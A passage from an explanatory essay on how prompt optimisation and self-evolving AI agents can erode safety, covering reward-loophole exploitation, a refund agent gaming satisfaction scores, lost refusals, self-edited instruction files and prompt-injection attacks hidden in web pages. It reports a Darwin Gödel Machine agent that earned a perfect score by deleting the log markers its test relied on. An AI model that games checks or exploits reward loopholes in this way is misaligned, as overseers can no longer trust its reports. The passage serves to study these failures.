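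The optimisers had rarely deleted the requirements. The key phrase was still in the prompt in 61 of 63 checks, so a search for missing rules would have found almost nothing wrong. Including the rules in the score worked better. With GEPA, the share of responses in the exact format rose from 19% to 74%, but accuracy fell by six points.

None of these requirements concerned harmful requests, so the experiment can't rule out a loss of refusals like SE-Agent's. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It searched over prompts and the code around a model, and its safety measure gave equal weight to refusing unsafe requests and helping with harmless ones. A search that scored only accuracy reached 0.569 on this measure, and one that also scored safety and token use reached 0.781. Part of the difference came from written safety guidance given to the model that did the searching.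 Without that guidance, the score was 0.716. TextGrad reached 0.747 without a separate safety objective, so leaving one out doesn't always lead to a low safety score.

An average can also hide damage to what it measures. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), results changed on up to 17 questions when the net change was only one question. Some of these changes were probably noise.

### Would a reader notice?

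Unwanted behaviour is easy to find if the prompt describes it. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on tasks whose reward had a loophole, and the optimised prompts described in plain language how to exploit it. They explain that this should be expected because GEPA doesn't change the weights, so a strategy it learns has to be in the prompt. Deleting the descriptions of the loophole before using the prompts helped.

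That argument covers strategies that the score rewards, but it helps less with side effects. Strategies for fixing bugs presumably contain no sentence about malware that a reviewer could delete. In the HotpotQA test, a reviewer who didn't know about the 200-token limit might have seen that a prompt encouraged reasoning and approved of it. The refund records are an intermediate case, because anyone could read that refunds had a 95% success rate but would also need to ask what the rate left out.

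### Faster search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to study what happens when an agent improves quickly by the wrong standard. Every member of a lineage chooses one of two actions. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, the same for everybody, and only the members whose action matches the state have offspring. If the first state occurs with probability p, and a fraction f of the lineage chooses the action that matches it, the average logarithm of the lineage's growth is

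log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

where m is the number of offspring per successful member. Growth is highest when f equals p. If everybody chose the more promising action, the lineage would die out the first time the other state occurred. For any other f, the loss in growth is

R(f) = p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f)).

Lo and Zhao add a third mechanism, agent-directed evolution, to Darwinian selection and Lamarckian learning. Before it learns, the agent generates several variants of its behaviour and decides how many to try. An evaluator picks the variant closest to the target, and learning continues from that variant.

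Suppose the true optimum is 0.8, but the evaluator's target is 0.6, and the agent's behaviour starts at 0.75. The measured loss below comes from the same formula with 0.6 in place of p:

| Behaviour f | True loss | Loss measured by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.054 |
| 0.70 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| 0.65 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.092 | 0.000 |

The measured result improves at every step while the true loss grows thirteenfold. In each generation, the lineage typically grows to 99.3% of its best possible size at the start but only about 91% at the end, so it would have done better without any of the improvements.

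The damage happens sooner when the agent searches more. If learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the behaviour and the wrong target in each generation, the behaviour takes 26 generations to come within 0.01 of that target. If the agent also tries ten variants per generation, and each can close up to half of the gap, it usually takes four generations.

Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake if some members have kept the right behaviour, because reproduction depends on the real environment and not on the evaluator. If 1% of the population is still at 0.8 when everybody else has reached 0.6, the correct lineage needs about 50 generations to make up half the population. If the target had been 0.75, a smaller error, it would need about 650 generations.

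The model partly assumes its conclusion, since search and learning always move towards the evaluator's target. Its main contribution is calculating how much search speeds up the error and how slowly selection corrects a small error. It fits the refund agent only loosely, because real customers don't all want the same thing on the same day. Still, both cases need feedback from outside the score, which for the refund agent could be the company's accounts.

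Lo and Zhao also give a real example of a search that satisfied a flawed evaluator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a test checked whether agents falsely reported using a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the test depended on.

### One memory or many agents?

The memory experiments show that saved text can change one agent's later behaviour in ways nobody chose. SE-Agent and the refund agent each had a single memory, with no others competing with it, so the experiments don't show such a change spreading through many agents as the agents or notes that carry it get copied more often than others.

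The closest evidence is the spread of wrong answers in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, but in that market a program copied the prompts under a fixed payment rule. No comparable measurement exists for the notes and skills that agents pass on in ordinary work, with or without human review.

Liu and colleagues studied a more natural setting, though without competition between texts. For 48 hours, they let agents built with the open-source agent program OpenClaw use Moltbook, a social network for agents. Each agent could edit a file of its own core instructions. Some models changed their files a lot and others hardly at all. Agents whose original files stressed security made few changes.

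The researchers then took the file that one agent, running on MiniMax-M2.1, had edited and gave it to four models, including MiniMax-M2.1 itself. They tested each model with 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. Across the four models, successful attacks fell from 35 out of 120 with the original file to 24 with the edited one.

So an agent's unsupervised edits can also make other models safer, at least against this kind of attack. This is probably because of what the agents had been reading on Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. Behaviour did transfer through text, but the researchers chose which file to copy, so the result can't show which files would have spread by themselves.

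*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that small losses could build up unnoticed over generations. If each generation loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules, the total loss after 50 generations is about 40%. This calculation assumes that every generation loses the same share and that nothing restores it. Safety declined gradually in the self-training models that Shao and colleagues followed, but it collapsed suddenly in the refund simulation and didn't decline at all on Moltbook.

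### Is this just a badly chosen score?

A sceptic could say that these are ordinary errors of specification, which can be explained without evolution. The refund agent was scored on customer satisfaction and found a reliable way to satisfy customers. Programmers have long known that a system will exploit a score that leaves out part of what they want, and the remedy is to write a better score. In Lo and Zhao's model, the wrong target causes the harm, and natural selection slowly repairs it.

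This reply seems right for the refund agent. It fits SE-Agent less well, because the coding score measured coding correctly and the damage was to something else. If the missing safety test counted as an error of specification, so would almost any side effect, and the term would explain little. Evolution doesn't explain SE-Agent's change either, since nothing was competing. In the terms of the Price equation, the change came from transmission. The most likely cause is how the model responds to a long prompt full of advice on completing tasks.

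An evolutionary account is useful when the number of copies matters. Suppose many projects copy an instruction file because it makes their agents faster, but one line in it weakens a safety check. That line will spread along with the useful ones, even if every project scores its own agents sensibly. How far it spreads will depend on how useful the rest of the file is.
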